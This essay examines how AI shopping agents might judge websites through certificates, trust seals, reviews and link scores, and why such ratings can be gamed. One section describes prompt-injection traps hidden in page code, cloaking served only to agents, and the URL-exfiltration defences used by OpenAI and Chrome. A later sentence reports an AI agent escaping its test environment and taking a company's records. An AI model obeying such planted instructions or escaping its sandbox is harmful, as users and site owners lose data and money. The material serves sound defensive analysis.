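# Website ratings and certificates as trust signals for AI agents

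## What website ratings are and how an AI agent reads them

A website rating is a judgement of a website that one party issues so that others can rely on it. Examples include the certificate behind an https address, the "verified" badge at the bottom of a shop's page, the stars beside a seller's name, and the warning a browser shows in place of a suspected scam. Nearly all ratings were designed for people, but AI agents now read them too. These agents are programs built around a language model that open web pages, compare what they find, and can fill in forms or pay on a user's behalf. The body or system that issues a rating is called the rater, and an agent that reads a rating and acts on it is called the relying agent.

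Ratings could help AI agents decide which sites to trust and which to avoid. But site owners have reason to manipulate ratings that bring in customers, and a rater that many agents follow can influence which sites get visitors.

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a drain pump for an old dishwasher. The manufacturer no longer stocks it, but the agent finds a shop that has one left at a fair price. Neither the user nor the agent has dealt with this shop before. Its page shows a "Verified Secure Merchant" badge and a score of 4.8 stars, and the browser finds a valid web certificate. The agent has to decide whether to pay.

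The certificate is hard to fake, but it has almost no bearing on whether the pump will arrive. It shows that a certificate authority, an organisation whose signature browsers accept, confirmed that the applicant controlled the shop's domain name. It also lets the browser encrypt the connection. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, gives these certificates free to more than 700 million websites and requires only that applicants demonstrate control of the domain. Fraudsters control the domains of their own shops, so they can get certificates too.

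A badge on an online shop's website may be a trust seal, a mark showing that a certifier has approved the site's privacy, security or conduct. A certifier is a rater that checks a site against stated criteria and issues a pass, usually for a fee paid by the site. The badge may also be a picture that the shop's owner copied from elsewhere. Even a real seal covers only the certifier's criteria. These may concern the wording of a privacy policy or a malware scan, which have little to do with whether the shop has an item in stock or will deliver it.

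The star rating may come from a review platform, in which case it summarises the opinions of buyers who chose to write reviews, plus any reviews the shop bought. If the rating appears only on the shop's own page, the owner could have typed it in. So the agent has an encrypted connection to whoever controls the domain name, and two statements that person may have made up.

### The main kinds of rating

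Some identity certificates require stricter checks than those Let's Encrypt issues. For an Extended Validation certificate, the authority also checks which legal entity controls the site, along with its place of business and registration number. But under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), the certificate covers only identity. It gives no assurance that the holder is actively in business, obeys the law, deals honestly or is "safe" to do business with. NAVER Cloud Trust Services, a Korean certificate authority, has a similar disclaimer in its policy. Knowing the holder's identity still helps a cheated buyer decide whom to sue, and the Forum lists helping police investigations among the certificates' secondary purposes.

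The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers. Under its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, an ordinary web certificate has lasted at most 200 days since March 2026. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 days in March 2029, when an authority will also have to repeat its check of the domain if the last one is more than 10 days old. More frequent renewal keeps the link between a site and its domain up to date, but it adds no check on how the owner behaves. According to the same document, the rules bind a certificate authority only once browser makers adopt and enforce them.

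The strength of a trust signal as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the share of trustworthy sites that have the signal divided by the share of untrustworthy sites that have it. For a certificate that nearly every site can get for free, this ratio must be close to 1.

A blocklist is a list of sites that a browser, mail server or agent refuses or warns about. Sites don't apply to be on it. A site's absence means only that no scanner or complainant has flagged it yet, so a blocklist can give an agent a reason to avoid the pump shop but little reason to buy there.

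Review scores average customers' ratings, and their quality depends on who writes the reviews and which ones the platform removes. For editorial ratings of news publishers, analysts at a firm such as NewsGuard read a site and grade its practices, including whether it corrects errors and names its owners. The grade applies to the publisher's general practices, so an article from a highly rated site may still be wrong.

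A reputation score is a number that a program computes from a site's or seller's past conduct, links or feedback. The best-known score based on links is Google's original PageRank, which counted each link to a page as a vote and gave more weight to votes from pages that had many links to them. Security firms instead compute scores from a site's history, including the domain's age and any malware it has hosted.

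| Rating | Who issues it | Who pays | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity certificate | A certificate authority that browser makers accept | The site, or donors where the certificate is free | Expires after a fixed term; the authority can revoke it earlier |
| Trust seal | A certifier | The site, usually by a yearly fee | At renewal, or when the certifier checks again |
| Blocklist | A browser maker, security firm or volunteer group | The issuer or its subscribers | As scanners and complaints turn up new sites |
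| Review score | A review platform or marketplace | Often the businesses under review, through subscriptions or commissions | With each new review |
| Editorial rating | Analysts or journalists at a rating firm | Readers, advertisers and technology companies that license it | When an analyst reviews the site again |
| Link- or history-based score | A search engine or security firm | The operator or its customers | When the operator collects new data and recomputes |

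Some certifiers also receive outside funding. The Internet Security Research Group, the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, reports receiving €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, to prepare Let's Encrypt for attacks by quantum computers. Most certifiers have no such funder and get their income from the sites they judge.

### How a rating gets to the agent

An AI agent gets a website's ratings from text or code on the page, from a lookup by the browser or a tool, or from associations that the model learned in training. The site's owner has a different amount of control over each of these three sources.

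A website's owner controls everything on the page, and an agent often reads more of it than a person sees. The agent may read the HTML code, including comments and the labels that screen readers use. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind catalogue of attacks on agents, includes two examples of instructions to agents that a person viewing the page would not see. One, in a comment in the page's code, is to summarise the page as a five-star review. The other, in text placed far outside the visible screen, is to report that a company's security practices are excellent.

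Such tricks sometimes work. Franklin and colleagues cite a test by Verma and Yadav on 280 web pages, in which instructions hidden in the HTML altered 15% to 29% of summaries, depending on the model. They also cite the WASP benchmark, where attackers partly took over agents in up to 86% of scenarios by planting simple instructions in web content, but achieved their full goal far less often. Both results are from 2025, and newer models may do better.

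A site owner can also send agents a page that human visitors never see. Franklin and colleagues describe work by Zychlinski, who set out how a server can recognise an agent by its browser settings, network address and behaviour, then send it a page that looks identical to the normal one but contains planted instructions. This is a variant of cloaking, an older trick in which a site shows a rater's scanner a clean page and real visitors a harmful one.

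In a lookup, the browser or a tool queries the rater directly, so the site's owner cannot write the answer. The same is true of certificates, even though the site's own server sends them, because the browser checks the certificate authority's signature, which the owner cannot produce without the authority's private key. Authorities have sometimes issued certificates to the wrong people, but that is a different failure from forgery. An owner can still manipulate the rater's inputs by cloaking the site from the scanner or by posting reviews under many invented identities, which is called a Sybil attack.

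A certifier can make its seal safer to check by keeping a public register of approved domains. The agent can then look up the pump shop's domain in the register and ignore the badge image. It needs to know the register's address beforehand, because the shop's owner controls where the badge links.

The effect of a rating also depends on whether the browser or the language model acts on it. If the browser receives the rating and refuses to load the page, the page's content can't influence the model. When a tool instead passes a score to the model as text, the model weighs it against everything else it has read, including the shop's own promotional text.

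The last way an agent can rate a website is through what its model learned in training. A language model has processed a lot of text about well-known retailers, newspapers and universities, and it may favour a familiar name without looking anything up. The pump shop's owner cannot change these associations on the day of the sale. Over a longer period, someone can plant text where developers will collect it for the next model, and Franklin and colleagues cite research suggesting that larger models may be more susceptible to such poisoning. Impersonation is quicker, because the model associates trust with a name and anyone can put a famous name on a page. Training also updates ratings slowly. The model has learned nothing about a shop that opened after the developers gathered their data, and it still links a firm that has since changed hands to its old reputation.

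### What agents check today

OpenAI and Google have both described what their agents check before opening or acting on a page. A site's general reputation is a small part of the checks Google describes and almost no part of those OpenAI describes.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes an attack that steals data through web addresses. If planted text gets an agent to open a web address with the user's email address added to the end, the owner of the receiving server can read the email address in the server's log. The request may happen in the background, where the user doesn't see it. OpenAI considers limiting the agent to well-known sites helpful but insufficient. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so an attacker can use a link that starts at a trusted domain and ends at a hostile one. Strict lists of allowed sites also produce frequent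 false alarms, which train people to click through warnings without thinking.

OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address is already public. A crawler with no access to users' conversations builds an index of addresses found on the open web. If the address is in the index, it is unlikely to contain this user's private data, and the agent loads it automatically. If it isn't, the agent tries another site or the user gets a warning. According to OpenAI, the check also covers navigation in its Atlas browser and searches and navigation in Deep Research, its tool for longer investigations.

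None of this helps much with the pump, because a fraudulent shop passes the check if its product page is in the index. OpenAI acknowledges that the check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

OpenAI's index also affects sites whose owners ask not to be included. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to those sites, which adds a step for visitors who come through ChatGPT. The confirmation protects privacy, as OpenAI says, but it also works a little like a blocklist entry, and OpenAI runs both the crawler and the agent.

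Google's Chrome browser applies more checks. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a classifier that checks every page the agent sees for planted instructions. It runs alongside Safe Browsing, Google's service for detecting dangerous sites, and a model on the user's device that looks for scams. When the agent's model composes a web address, a fixed rule restricts it to known public addresses, much as at OpenAI. The agent must also ask the user before visiting any site on a separate list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services. That list is based on how much harm a mistake could do, so it includes honest sites.

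Chrome also limits which sites the agent may use during a task. When the agent tries to open a new site, a second model checks whether the site is relevant to the user's request. This model receives only a description of the proposed action, not the page's content, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. Parker notes that the first release tracked only the sites where the agent may click and type.

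The pump shop would probably get past all of these safeguards. It is relevant to the task, its page need not contain any instructions to the agent, and if it is new, it may not be on any blocklist. Chrome's agent is supposed to ask the user for permission before payment, but the user would be judging by the same badge and 4.8-star rating. Neither company describes checking trust seals, review scores or editorial ratings.

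### A score for each domain's record

Franklin and colleagues propose something closer to a rating made for agents. They suggest that reputation systems for the open web could "score domain reliability based on historical data regarding malicious content hosting". This is one sentence in a list of mitigations that also includes web standards for sites to declare content intended for AI, rules requiring agents to give citations users can verify, and filters that would judge a source's credibility before its content reaches the model. They offer no design for the score and don't say who would keep the record, what would count as malicious, what score a new domain would start with, or how an owner could contest a bad one.

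A rating based on a domain's record of hosting malicious content would be hard to design, because somebody must first notice the content and connect it to the domain. Franklin and colleagues list detection and attribution among the main unsolved challenges, since a trap can look like ordinary persuasive writing and may take effect long after the agent's visit.

Scoring whole domains is also awkward. Parker lists user reviews and third-party frames (parts of a page that load from another site) among the places where planted instructions appear, so an attack can reach an agent from a domain with a clean record. Giving a large marketplace a low score because of a few bad listings would penalize every honest seller there. As OpenAI points out, a site can also forward an agent to another domain, and a good score for the first domain is no evidence that the last one is safe.

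For the pump purchase, the score would measure the wrong thing, because a shop that takes payment and ships nothing may never host malicious content. If the shop opened last month, it has hardly any history of either fraud or malicious content. The proposal looks more useful for the narrower job of keeping agents away from domains that have attacked visitors before. Blocklists already do this for people by marking a domain as blocked or not, and a score would add degrees of suspicion.

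### The Agent Name Service

Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, argues in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that agents need a shared way to identify whom they are dealing with, and that the Domain Name System (DNS) can supply one. DNS is the directory that translates names such as Wikipedia.org into the numerical addresses of servers. An AI travel agent, for example, has to tell an airline's real booking system from a convincing fake. Sine also imagines a supplier that buys the AI agent a customer uses for purchasing, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. The Agent Name Service (ANS) would let a business check who operates an agent, whether its software matches the registered version, and whether the owner or the software has changed.

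*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) introduced a registry of the same name that uses certificates to verify agents. None of the draft's four authors worked at GoDaddy, which contributed to the later standard. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to take on ANS, and the project launched there on 10 November. The foundation says that eleven organisations support the project and that the specification has seven documents. An operator registers an agent under a domain name, with a version number, and publishes its identity through DNS. The system keeps public logs for audits and monitors the records for unauthorised changes, and agents can verify one another before they do business.

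GoDaddy describes itself as the world's largest domain registrar, and ANS makes a domain name the foundation of every agent's identity. In CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* (2026), Alan Wallace points out this commercial interest and a similar one behind a rival, DNSid, which came out of the domain company Identity Digital. With DNSid, an agent's owner publishes a single signed record in DNS. Wallace also reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, in a June review, found only mock cryptography, for demonstration, in the ANS reference implementation. Sine may still be right about impostors, but these points are a reason to be careful with the suggestion that identity is the main thing missing.

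GoDaddy and the DNS company Infoblox want trust decisions to rest on open signals that anyone can verify cryptographically rather than on proprietary reputation scores, according to Channel Post MEA's *Infoblox and GoDaddy Support Open Standards*. A good argument for this is that using a proprietary score requires trusting whoever computes it. But a signature can establish only who runs the pump shop's sales agent and whether its software has changed. Somebody still has to observe and judge whether the shop ships what it sells. A stable identity would at least give that observer something to attach the record to.

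Names for agents would also let a site identify its visitors. Wallace describes an AI security agent that escaped a researcher's test environment in October 2026 and took records from WorkOS, a login software company. WorkOS could not find the agent's owner until the researcher came forward, and a verifiable name might have identified the owner at once. Franklin and colleagues see a drawback in this disclosure. If agents had to identify themselves whenever they opened a page, a hostile site would know which visitors were agents and could prepare a page for each. An agent that gave its name only when it was about to sign in or pay would reduce that risk.

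## When theory says a paid certifier stays honest

The "Verified Secure Merchant" badge on the pump shop's page should raise an agent's confidence only if trustworthy shops carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derives this condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let T stand for a trustworthy site, U for an untrustworthy one and S for a site that has the seal. P(T) is the probability that a site is trustworthy before the agent looks for a seal, and P(S | T) is the share of trustworthy sites that have one. Once the agent sees the seal, the probability becomes

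P(T | S) = P(S | T) P(T) / [P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | U) P(U)]

The seal is good news if this is greater than P(T). Dividing by P(T) and multiplying by the denominator turns that condition into P(S | T) > P(S | T) P(T) + P(S | U) P(U). Because P(T) = 1 − P(U), this simplifies to P(S | T) P(U) > P(S | U) P(U). Cancelling P(U) gives P(S | T) > P(S | U), so the likelihood ratio must be above 1.

When the agent sees the seal, the odds that the site is trustworthy are multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If 950 of 1,000 shops are trustworthy, the odds before seeing a seal are 19 to 1. The table compares two invented seals.

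| | Informative seal | Adverse seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy shops that have it | 380 of 950 (40%) | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Untrustworthy shops that have it | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a shop with the seal is trustworthy | 98.7% | 90.5% |
| Chance that a shop without it is trustworthy | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The informative seal cuts the risk of a bad shop from 5% to 1.3%. The adverse seal nearly doubles the 5% risk, but nine in ten shops that carry it are still trustworthy, so most customers who rely on the seal will be satisfied and see no reason to doubt it.

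Edelman also proves that a seal passes the test exactly when sites with it are trustworthy more often than sites without it. This condition is easier to check because a researcher can compare the two groups directly.

### Why untrustworthy sites may want a seal more

A seal has a ratio below 1 when untrustworthy sites apply for it more eagerly than others and the certifier doesn't turn them away. Economists call the first condition adverse selection, a term from insurance. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gives the example of medical insurance for people over 65. As the premium rises, buyers are increasingly people who expect to need treatment, so the average customer is sicker.

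In Akerlof's main model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all of them have to sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars of quality 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer. At any other price, buyers would also get at most three quarters of what they paid, so no cars are sold. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out, as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

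A certifier that checks applicants could bring some of that business back. If it collects a fee without checking, its seal is worth most to shops that depend on strangers, including fraudulent shops, which need a new victim for every sale. Established shops with returning customers can do without the seal. Edelman's data on the privacy certifier TRUSTe fit this pattern.

Edelman gives two reasons why a worthless seal may survive, even though readers should learn to ignore it and sites should then stop paying for it. Some readers learn slowly and judge a seal by the sites that had it in earlier years, so a certifier that starts with reputable members can later use that reputation to sell seals to worse sites. Other readers never learn, and if there are enough of them, sites earn enough from their business to cover the fee.

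AI agents could learn faster than individual shoppers. With the adverse seal in the table, about 9.5% of sealed shops are bad, against 4.5% of the rest. A standard statistical test would need roughly 400 purchases from each group to detect that difference four times out of five. Few shoppers will ever buy from that many shops, but a company whose agents shop for millions of people could collect the data quickly. It would also have to find out which purchases went wrong, which is easy when a pump never arrives but hard when a shop sells the buyer's email address months later.

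Agents that compute a seal's track record would protect their own users, but they would probably not end worthless seals, because sites would keep paying for them as long as enough people still relied on them when shopping. An agent can also be slow to notice that a seal has become less reliable, if it averages the seal's record over ten years or if its model learned the seal's name from old web pages.

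### What a single certifier reveals

Even a certifier that checks every applicant accurately and never lies can choose how much to reveal. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) shows that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

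*The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) sets out the assumptions behind models of this kind. The seller knows the quality of the good and the buyers don't. The certifier commits to a fee and a rule for what it will disclose, and then the seller decides whether to apply. Buyers pay what they expect the good to be worth, knowing that a seller without a certificate either chose not to get one or failed to. In Lizzeri's version the fee is flat.

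In an invented example, four shops each sell one pump that costs them nothing. Buying from the best shop is worth $100 to the customer, from the second $60 and from the third $20. The fourth shop is a fraud that steals card details, so a purchase there is worth minus $20. Without a certifier, buyers would pay the average of the four, $40.

If the certifier published exact grades for a flat fee, its best fee would be $60, which two shops would pay, for a total of $120. If it instead gave the same seal, with no grade, to every shop except the fraud, a sealed pump would sell for $60, the average value of the three honest shops' pumps. Buyers would know that a shop without the seal was the fraud, so it would sell nothing. Each honest shop would pay up to $60 for the seal, and the certifier would collect $180, everything the honest shops earn, for a check that prevents $20 of harm.

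If none of the shops applied, their pumps would sell for $40 each, and no shop would gain by being the only one to pay $60 for a seal. But once the other honest shops have applied, the last one has to apply too or look like the fraud. A developer could put websites in the same position by instructing agents to avoid every site without a certain seal.

Pass-or-fail labels are common in practice. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, point out that certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory usually keep exact test results confidential. They also compare two American energy labels, the voluntary Energy Star, which shows only that a product meets a standard, and the mandatory EnergyGuide, which gives the product's exact energy use.

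Lizzeri's result is sensitive to its assumptions. *Monopoly intermediary and information transmission* (Quesada and Peyrache, 2003) finds that when buyers dislike risk, the certifier fully discloses every quality above a threshold. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that if sellers can choose how good to make their product, a certifier raises quality, though not as far as full information would. The result also depends on the flat fee. Pollrich and Strausz show that a certifier that can charge different fees for different grades could publish exact grades and earn just as much. In the example, it would charge the three shops $100, $60 and $20, which again totals $180. A law that required flat fees could therefore leave readers with less information and the certifier with the same profit.

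### Bribes and future fees

Lizzeri's certifier always keeps to its announced rule. In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) asks when a certifier would be better off taking a bribe.

In this model, a new seller arrives each period with one item, whose value to buyers is equally likely to be anything from $0 to, say, $100. An honest certifier announces the exact value for a fee. Suppose the fee is $25 and checking an item costs the certifier nothing. Sellers with items worth more than $50 apply, and the other items sell uncertified for their average value, $25. Half of all sellers apply, so the certifier expects to earn $12.50 per period.

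The owner of a worthless item gets $25 without a certificate and would get $100 with a false top grade, so a bribe of up to $75 is worth paying. Buyers discover the lie when they use the item, and after that they never trust the certifier again. It stays honest if the bribe is worth no more than the future fees it would lose. With the top value set to 1 instead of $100, the condition is

λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ / (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

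Here p is the fee, c is the cost of a check, and 1 − 2p is the share of sellers who apply. The discount factor δ is today's value of a dollar received next period. The value to the certifier of each dollar of bribe is λ, which is below 1 if the bribe has to be disguised in a way that wastes some of it.

If λ is 1 and δ is 0.9, the future fees are worth 9 × $12.50 = $112.50 today, more than the $75 bribe, so the certifier stays honest. If δ is 0.8 instead, they are worth only $50, and the certifier takes the bribe. A certifier that expects to close soon, or to lose its customers to a newer kind of rating, has a similar incentive to take the bribe.

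If two certifiers share the applicants equally and δ is again 0.9, each has future fees worth $56.25, so each would take the $75 bribe. No other fee would keep both of them honest. This is why Strausz describes honest certification as a natural monopoly, a service that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Price competition also leads to a monopoly. Rivals undercut each other until the fee reaches the lowest level at which buyers would still believe a certifier, about $13 in this example, and at that fee only a certifier with the whole market would refuse a bribe.

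Strausz also finds that honesty sometimes requires a fee above the one that would maximise a monopolist's profit. A higher fee discourages some applicants, which raises the average quality of uncertified items and so lowers what a bad seller would pay for a false grade. Here, raising the fee from the profit-maximising $25 to about $29, the level that best resists bribery, lowers the δ needed for honesty only from 0.857 to 0.854.

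The case for a single certifier also depends on the numbers. If bribes must take the form of unneeded consulting contracts and only half their value reaches the certifier, the temptation falls to $37.50, and both competing certifiers would stay honest.

### Shopping for a good rating

A site may not need to bribe any certifier, because it can apply to several honest ones and display only the results it likes. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) studies this problem among credit rating agencies, which grade the risk of bonds and other investments.

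In the paper's 2010 draft, an agency examines an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, and the agency's assessment is sometimes wrong. The issuer sees the report first and pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors are sophisticated and infer that a missing rating was probably bad. Other, more trusting investors take published ratings at face value and infer nothing from a missing one.

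When sites can shop among certifiers, a seal becomes weaker evidence of trustworthiness, even if nobody lies or takes a bribe. Suppose each certifier passes 80% of trustworthy sites and mistakenly passes 20% of untrustworthy ones. With one certifier, a trustworthy site is 4 times as likely to have a seal as an untrustworthy one, which is a likelihood ratio of 4. If every site applies to two certifiers whose mistakes are independent, 96% of trustworthy sites and 36% of untrustworthy ones can show at least one seal, so the ratio for having a seal falls to 2.7. With five certifiers it is 1.5. But an agent that could see both results from two certifiers would do much better than with one, since two passes together have a ratio of 16.

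Bolton and colleagues prove that, when agencies report truthfully and enough investors are trusting, one agency serves the market better than two. A second agency gives the issuer another chance to get a rating that misleads trusting investors. Agencies may also inflate ratings deliberately if the fees from inflating exceed what they expect to lose from a damaged reputation. Two truthful agencies are better than one that inflates, but this situation can arise only when few investors are trusting.

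Evidence from the bond market partly supports the model. Bolton and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as the agency Fitch took market share from its two larger rivals. Shopping can't easily explain that decline, because the two rivals rated nearly every bond. Evidence on shopping is mixed. Two studies found that complex securities rated by only one agency later had more and larger downgrades, as expected if issuers had hidden other ratings. Another found no sign that securities with several ratings defaulted less.

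Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they see the rating, which removes the agency's reward for inflating it. They also recommend that agencies disclose every rating an issuer asks for, which stops issuers from shopping for the most favorable one. Because payment in advance also weakens an agency's reason to do careful work, they want a regulator to oversee its methods.

Certifiers' public registers would do the same for websites if they listed refusals as well as passes. An agent could then see a shop's results from every certifier it trusts. Blocklists have less of this problem because their operators list sites without asking permission.

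### One certifier or several

Strausz gives reasons to prefer a single certifier, as do Bolton and colleagues. Lizzeri gives a reason to prefer several, since competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know. They disagree because their models make different assumptions about what certifiers and sellers can do. Lizzeri's certifier can't lie, so a rival can only push it to disclose more. Strausz's certifier can lie, and a rival takes away part of the income that keeps it honest. In Bolton and colleagues' model, sellers can hide bad ratings, which is easier when they have more agencies to choose from.

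Shopping looks like the easiest of these problems to fix, because publishing all results would remove most of it. The bribery argument would still apply, and a sole certifier would still have its power. Akerlof warned in 1970 that in the private institutions that arise to deal with uncertain quality, "concentrations of power - with ill consequences of their own - can develop".

The later models measure that power in fees and lost trade. None includes a certifier that rejects an honest site at a government's request or because the site competes with one of the certifier's business partners. If most agents avoided sites without the certifier's seal, a rejected site could lose much of its traffic.

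A monopoly may also weaken the threat that keeps Strausz's certifier honest, which is that readers will leave if it lies. Bolton and colleagues mention in a footnote that investors who catch the only agency lying have no other agency to turn to. Developers whose agents all depended on one certifier might also keep using it after it lied, and a certifier that expects them to stay has less to lose by taking a bribe.

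### Mistakes, liability and who pays

Strausz assumes that the certifier's tests are perfect and that buyers recognise every false certificate. Real certifiers make mistakes in good faith. If one certificate in 100 were wrong by accident, buyers who abandoned a certifier at its first error would have a 63% chance of abandoning an honest one within 100 certificates. Buyers therefore have to tolerate some errors, and a dishonest certifier can hide bribed certificates among them. Bolton and colleagues allow for mistakes, but they assume that investors can tell a mistake from a lie after a default, an assumption they admit is somewhat extreme.

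Legal liability could provide some of the deterrence that these models leave to reputation. Stolper, who also studies certifiers paid by sellers, notes that those caught inflating certificates often pay a fine but only rarely lose all their business. In the example with two certifiers, each would lose $56.25 in future fees by taking a $75 bribe. Adding a $19 fine that was sure to be imposed would make the bribe unprofitable for both, without giving either a monopoly.

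Seal programmes have tried to avoid liability for their certifications. Edelman reports that TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications and that BBBOnLine, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable for their worst misjudgements when they fail to take reasonable care. Another approach is to stop sellers from choosing and paying their own certifiers, as in a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

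Readers could also pay for ratings themselves. *Certification in Concentrated Markets* (Stahl and Strausz, 2012) argues that it is better for the seller to initiate certification. A seller who knows that the product is good can use a certificate to signal its quality, while a buyer who pays for one uses it to inspect the seller. The benefit of that signal has to be weighed against the risk that sellers who pay will bribe certifiers or shop around for a favorable rating.

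AI agents may change this comparison, because a company that runs agents could buy one rating of the pump shop and use it for all its customers. The rater would then have less reason to please shops and more reason to please the company, which might have shops of its own to promote. An open score that nobody pays for would avoid both problems, but a site could try to manipulate it by creating many fake identities, known as a Sybil attack.

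## Why open scores can be faked and what follows when agents share one

An open score is easy to attack because a program computes it from links or ratings, and anyone can make more of those. PageRank, the link score Google started with, is a good example. Picture someone who wanders the web at random. On each page this person usually follows one of the links, but sometimes gives up and jumps to a random site. A site's PageRank is the share of time the wanderer spends there. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, writes the rule as

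r = α Mᵀ r + (1 − α) v

Here r is the list of scores and α is the chance of following a link. M holds the chances of moving from one site to another through a link, and v holds the chances of landing on each site after a jump. In standard PageRank, all the entries of v are equal.

Take four sites. A repair forum links to a trade magazine and to an established parts shop, and both link back to the forum. The pump shop, which in this example is a fraud, also links to the forum, but nobody links to the pump shop. Let α be 0.8 (0.85 is more usual, but 0.8 makes the sums easier). Each site gets 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.05 from random jumps, and the pump shop gets nothing else. If the forum's score is F, the magazine and the parts shop each score 0.05 + 0.4F. The forum collects from all three of the other sites:

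F = 0.05 + 0.8 × (0.05 + 0.4F + 0.05 + 0.4F + 0.05) = 0.17 + 0.64F

So F is 0.17 ÷ 0.36, or 0.472.

Now the pump shop's owner registers one fake site that links to the shop, then changes the shop's only link to point to the fake. A wanderer who lands on either site bounces between them until the next random jump. With five sites, each site gets 0.04 from random jumps. If the pump shop's score is P, the fake scores 0.04 + 0.8P, so P = 0.04 + 0.8 × (0.04 + 0.8P), which gives P = 0.2. The same method works for six fakes that all trade links with the pump shop.

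| Site | No fakes | One fake | Six fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair forum | 0.472 | 0.289 | 0.144 |
| Trade magazine | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.078 |
| Parts shop | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.078 |
| Pump shop | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.322 |

One fake site is enough to raise the pump shop's score above the honest parts shop's, and six give it more than twice the forum's score, even though no honest site has changed a link. EigenTrust, a score designed for file-sharing networks, applies much the same calculation to the ratings users give one another, so false users can raise a score the way fake sites do here.

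### Why a better formula doesn't help

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is immune to Sybil attacks. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of links or ratings, so relabeling the nodes doesn't change the scores (Traupman).

This is because the pump shop's owner can copy the whole four-site web, links included. Each copy then has the same position as its original, so a symmetric function must give both the same score. Under PageRank, the real forum and the copied forum would each get 0.236. The owner can then sell pumps from the copied forum, and no site ranks above it. The only symmetric function that prevents this ranks every site equally, which makes it useless.

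A stronger version of the theorem, given in the lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), shows that a symmetric function fails even when the attacker may add only one node. An attacker would therefore not need to copy the whole web in practice.

The theorem does not establish how much an attack costs. Traupman describes two practical defences: making new identities more expensive, and detecting false ones so that the program can discount their ratings. But a detector that uses only the pattern of links is itself part of a symmetric function, so a perfect copy would get past it. Such a detector needs other evidence, such as payment records or domain registration dates.

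### Starting from trusted sites

A score can avoid the theorem's result by treating some sites differently from the start. Suppose that whenever the wanderer jumps, it goes to the repair forum instead of a random site. The forum is then the seed, the site from which the program measures trust. It scores 0.556, the magazine and the parts shop score 0.222 each, and the pump shop scores zero, however many fake sites its owner builds. EigenTrust similarly relies on agents that the designers trust in advance, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*.

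Seeds alone aren't enough, though. Suppose the parts shop sells the pump shop a link. If the pump shop keeps its own link to the forum, it scores 0.082, below the parts shop's 0.204. If it trades links with one fake site instead, it rises to 0.171 and overtakes the parts shop, which falls to 0.154. More fakes wouldn't raise its score any further.

Other formulas resist fakes better. In Loiseau's comparison, a score based on maximum flow, which limits how much trust each link can carry, stops owners from raising their own scores with fakes. All the trust that reaches the fakes has to come through links from honest sites, and adding fakes doesn't increase how much those links can carry. An owner can still overtake another site by cutting off trust that used to reach it through the owner's site. PathRank, which scores a site by its shortest path of trust from the seed, prevents this too, because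 sites that depend on a path through the owner's site are farther from the seed and already rank lower.

Somebody must still choose the seeds, and that choice strongly affects which sites get seen. A shop that sells only in Finnish may score zero because none of the seeds leads to a Finnish site. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) treats the problem as a game between rankers and spammers, in which resisting spam distorts the ranking. Whoever picks the seeds for millions of agents would have much the same power as the sole certifier in the economic models, without charging a fee.

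Newer proposals for scoring AI agents also depend on information from outside the graph. Seliuchenko's TrustFlow takes its starting values from each agent's public content, weighted by engagement and quality, and from outside signals of authority. Seliuchenko reports that attacks lowered the precision of search results by at most 4 percentage points in a test with 50 agents, two of them malicious. This is weak evidence about an attacker with thousands of identities. Attackers can also fake engagement, just as they can fake links.

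### Cheap names and honest newcomers

A site with a bad score can also start again under another name, which is called whitewashing. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) lists this as one of three main threats to reputation systems, along with false feedback and Sybil attacks. Whitewashing is easy on the web because a new domain costs little.

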